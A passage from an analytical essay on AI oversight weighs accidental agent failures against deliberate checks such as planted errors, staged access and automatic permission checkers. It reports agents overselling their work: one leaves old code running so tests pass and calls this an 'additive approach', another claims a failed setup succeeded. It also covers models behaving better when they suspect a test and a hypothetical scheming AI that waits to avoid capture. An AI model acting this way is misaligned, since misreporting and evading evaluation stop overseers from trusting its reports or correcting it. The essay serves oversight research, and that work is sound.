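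These remedies often reduced bad behaviour even when the cue was present, and Dubiński and colleagues don't recommend abandoning them. But they warn developers that a clean result on standard tests doesn't prove the problem has gone. Their experiments were small and artificial, and less of the problem remained when the training more closely resembled Anthropic's.

Training that fixes one fault can also make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven ways of training models with planted faults to behave more consistently. The training reduced reward hacking in 63% of 175 comparisons and broader misalignment in 72% of 160. But it reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in only 25% of 174, and usually increased it. Users are less likely to complain about a model that agrees with them than about one that cheats, so a developer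 guided by complaints could easily count the training as an improvement.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported trying to train covert behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They gave the models written rules against deceiving people or secretly withholding information, and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the share of cases in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's share fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

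The researchers also tried the method on a model they had trained to have a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, though they still found some misbehaviour when they probed further. This result is better evidence that the method fixed the underlying problem than a low rate of ordinary errors would be, because the researchers knew the goal was there.

However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made them behave better. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers altered the models' reasoning so that it no longer treated the situation as a test. The rate in ordinary use may therefore be higher than 0.4%.

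Suppose, for illustration, that a trained model acts covertly 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is about 0.4%, while the rate in ordinary use is 2%, five times as high. That would still be a large improvement on 13%. A more serious possibility is that a model behaves well in every test because it recognises all of them, and no measured rate can rule that out. Reading the model's written reasoning can't rule it out either, because the reasoning can omit what influenced the model.

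### Agents that oversell their work

Laboratory models with planted faults may not resemble the ones people use. In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described months of work with Anthropic's commercial models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large or difficult tasks they often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down whatever had gone wrong. When he asked one directly whether it had completed his instructions, it usually said right away that it hadn't.

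In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script reported that it had failed, but the model told Greenblatt that the job was done.

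Greenblatt's best guess is that developers rewarded work that looked successful on tasks that are hard to grade, and that the models learned a collection of habits for producing it. He doesn't think they were pursuing a secret plan. His explanation is close to what Wentworth predicted, although Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience. He also warns that typical users would see less of this behavior, because he gives agents unusually hard tasks and leaves them alone for unusually long.

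Greenblatt expects developers to fix the versions of this problem that are easiest to notice and measure. He gave a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour he described would be much rarer or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to judge.

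He also describes how a company could select for hidden problems without penalising any particular act. Developers try different training methods and keep the ones whose models behave well in use. Some of those models may have exploited their rewards during training but show no sign of it afterwards. A scheming model would fit that description, because it would have a reason to score well in training and to look harmless everywhere else.

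### Have later models borne him out?

His forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to score. The evidence so far broadly fits it. In its September 2026 assessment of its agents' break-ins, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 had shown had become less common across its released models. The company hypothesizes that changes to its training tasks caused the decline. But it acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

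So one measured fault became rarer while the measurements missed a more serious one. This doesn't directly test the forecast, because biased reasoning and overselling are different faults. A fair test would also have to give each new model tasks close to the limit of its ability, as Greenblatt did. If a developer used the same tasks every year, they would be easier for newer models, which might oversell less for that reason alone.

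When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it called the model its best aligned so far on nearly every measure. Working only from the published documents, Greenblatt guessed that it was only somewhat better behaved. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much like earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of the records from its behavioural testing, the model showed internal signs of suspecting a test without writing this down. This makes good results from those tests harder to trust.

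### Two worlds that look the same

Greenblatt describes several possible futures, two of which would produce the same clean record. In "Easyland", AI systems don't scheme and developers have solved the other problems or never had them. In "Lurkville", AI systems are scheming but wait for a good opportunity and never get caught. A clean record therefore wouldn't make either future more likely than the other, and a developer that started with a 10% suspicion of scheming should still have it after years without an incident.

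He thinks developers could know they were in Easyland if they were confident that their AI systems couldn't scheme without getting caught, for example because the systems couldn't behave consistently enough. Erratic failures could therefore be useful evidence even if they contained no warnings. If an agent would give away a deception on 5% of its long tasks, it would have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 tasks undetected (0.95⁵⁰). If reliability work cut the rate to 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 95%. The more reliable agent might be entirely honest, but its developer could no longer cite its carelessness as evidence of that.

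## Whether deliberate checks can replace accidental failures

A developer that makes its agent more reliable can replace the failures it removes with deliberate checks. It could plant errors for reviewers to find, release the agent to a few customers first, or keep a copy of the old version for study. Premise 4 assumes that nobody does this or that it doesn't work. If such checks restored all the lost protection, even the weak form of the argument would fail.

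### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security officers look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did.

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictitious. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. The system also records every miss, and European Union rules require extra training for officers who miss too many. These images don't endanger anyone, unlike a model trained to act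 against its users.

Officers' scores on planted images partly predict whether they catch real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

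But officers found planted threats more often than real ones, partly because some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers rated 600 planted images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The practical effect seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, estimated that removing the most telling flaw would raise the share of planted threats officers miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

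None of this shows that planted threats keep officers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets and giving feedback on them raised students' detection rate for other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without increasing false alarms. In another, students whose planted targets were all the same letter became no better at finding the other letter.

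Chen and Howe got less encouraging results from a simulation of breast screening in which each image had only one reader and planted targets replaced the second. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers didn't recommend a clinical trial.

A firm could plant errors in an agent's work in the same way, but its reviewers might learn to find only the kinds it plants. If it plants wrong totals in expense claims, for example, reviewers may still miss a concealed overspend. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI-written research, where planted errors measure how well people catch those kinds of error, but not how well they catch errors "no one thought to seed".

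Small firms would also learn slowly. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per officer for a score reliable enough to compare groups, and more to judge individuals. If a reviewer reads 250 pieces of an agent's work a week and the firm plants errors in 2% of them, collecting 100 results takes 20 weeks.

Even so, planted errors have an advantage over the visible failures in premise 2 because they can give people practice at finding silent errors. In the experiment with coding agents, programmers caught more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed.

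### Making people think first

Another way to keep people attentive is to make them think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these interventions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three deliberate checks with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

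| Choice of ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | With cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think gave more than three times as many correct answers, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful where following a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

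Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could easily discard the one that helps people catch the most errors.

### Proposals for agents

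Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents reduces the attention and skill that supervision needs. They want developers to build agents that support human attention, and firms that deploy agents to organise work around it. They report no experiment of their own and call for others to test their ideas. The table lists some of their main proposals and the nearest evidence for each.

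| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People record a decision before seeing the agent's | Developer | Reduced reliance on wrong advice about meals |
| The agent asks before consequential actions | Developer | Common in coding agents, but users often approve without reading |
| The agent acts freely within set limits | Developer | Cut one coding agent's requests for approval by 84% |
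| Someone plants known errors in the agent's work | Developer or deployer | Helped in some visual searches |
| People regularly do the task without AI | Deployer | No agent experiment in the paper |
| The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it | Deployer | No agent experiment in the paper |

The 84% is Anthropic's own figure, cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It comes from letting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, work without asking permission while it is in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. The figure measures how many interruptions users avoided, not how many errors they caught.

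Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer's judgement, so they can still work when that judgement has faded. That is an advantage over warning a tired reviewer to be careful. But the researchers acknowledge that a firm that records what its reviewers miss could use the records to punish them. Reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

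So deliberate checks can restore some of the attention that failures provide, perhaps more than failures provide now. But most of the evidence comes from people looking at baggage, letters and meals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on oversight in general for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments.

### Slowing the dangerous uses

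Deliberate measures have a clearer advantage in slowing adoption, because a rule can single out dangerous uses. Suppose people give an agent 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are dangerous. If the agent fails at random on 20% of jobs, it fails on 2 of the dangerous ones and 198 of the harmless ones. A rule that blocks 80% of dangerous jobs and 1% of harmless ones stops 8 dangerous jobs and about 10 harmless ones.

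Someone with a dangerous aim can also try again after a visible failure, so random failures mostly stop people who give up easily. If each attempt independently fails 20% of the time, three attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time (0.2³).

Developers can also learn from staged access, which means letting a few customers use the agent first and widening access only if the agent meets stated conditions. Suppose the agent does serious harm on one job in 1,000. A first stage of 3,000 jobs would include three such cases on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A developer that went straight to a million jobs would expect about 1,000 cases. Staging helps only if someone notices the early cases, so the first customers need closer monitoring than later ones.

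A release condition also makes the delay depend on the danger. A delay caused by hallucinations ends when the hallucinations stop, even if nobody has learned anything about what else might be wrong. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, the delay depended on the behaviour that worried the company.

Accidental failures have the advantage that nobody has to predict which uses are dangerous. If people lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, each step may be as harmless as letting an agent process a routine tax form. No list of dangerous uses would include that, but adoption would slow if the agent often got the form wrong. A government could require human staff to make some decisions, but only if it anticipated the problem.

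### Warnings without accidents

Incident reporting spreads what one organisation learns to others that haven't noticed the same problem. Anthropic, for example, found its own agents' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Mandatory reporting also lets rivals learn from failures a company would rather keep quiet. But reporting can only cover incidents that someone has detected.

Independent evaluators can look for problems that customers would never encounter. The UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 attack a real software project during a test, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. These findings are better evidence than an invented footnote because the evaluators were looking for dangerous behaviour.

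Christiano's point that researchers can still study untreated models applies here too. If a repair makes some tests less informative, a developer that kept a copy of the model from before the repair can still run those tests on the copy. However, tests on the old copy can't detect problems that later training introduced.

These checks need people with time to act on what they find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that AI systems already do most of the monitoring of AI research at these companies, and proposes two ways to measure whether people can still do their part of this work. One is the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The other is the time from an agent's action to a person's fix, including the wait between an automatic alert and human review.

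The wait for review can grow quickly. If staff can review 200 alerts a day and receive 300, they will have a backlog of 1,000 after ten days, and a new alert will wait five days. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service only about a week after the first alert.

Deliberate measures look clearly better than accidents as a source of warnings. They search for the behaviour that matters, can find silent failures and don't have to harm a customer first. A stronger argument for relying on accidental failures is that companies may not keep deliberate measures going.

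### Checks that people switch off

Deliberate checks such as reviews cost money every day, their benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, and a manager in a hurry can cancel them. On this view, the protection that failures such as hallucinations provide is worth having because nobody chose it and nobody can remove it to meet a deadline.

Coding agents provide the best evidence for this reply. Many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI search company Perplexity identified the same weakness.

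Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent do everything without asking. Keeping the requests on could mean answering hundreds in one session. People who report a problem aren't typical, so these figures don't show how common this is among users. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines more than growing trust.

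In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. That figure alone does not show that users were careless, because a careful person would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad.

A test that Anthropic ran is more informative. According to the developer blog Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic checker blocked 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At an 89% block rate, the checker would miss 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. If people then reviewed the commands it let through and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, 95 would remain. Asking for permission every time therefore adds very little protection and requires a lot of clicking.

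Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer this result, because it sells the product and reports that business customers who use automatic checking produce about 25% more code changes for review. An automatic checker can also fail in ways its developer didn't foresee. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Users who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people read a request when it is rare and covers something important. A plan isn't a complete safeguard, though, because agents sometimes do more than people asked while staying within their permissions.

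The reply is right that people remove or ignore deliberate friction when it gets in their way, but accidental failures are less permanent than it implies. Although a manager can't stop a model from hallucinating, its developer can, and usually has a commercial reason to. A manager can also drop the checks that hallucinations are supposed to encourage. Even when a failure persists, people may not stay cautious. Lawyers were still citing invented cases in their filings after three years of publicity about the problem.

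Airport screening has lasted because regulators in many countries require it, so a busy supervisor can't drop it. A similar rule would help in the insurance office that bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss. At error rates between 2.5% and 12.5%, that office would drop a review that is worth keeping once claimants' losses are counted.

But the rule has to require more than a person's approval. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents $40 of losses per file. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as people did in Anthropic's test, prevents $6.80 and still costs $20. An insurance regulator could copy the airports by planting errors in the files and requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of them.
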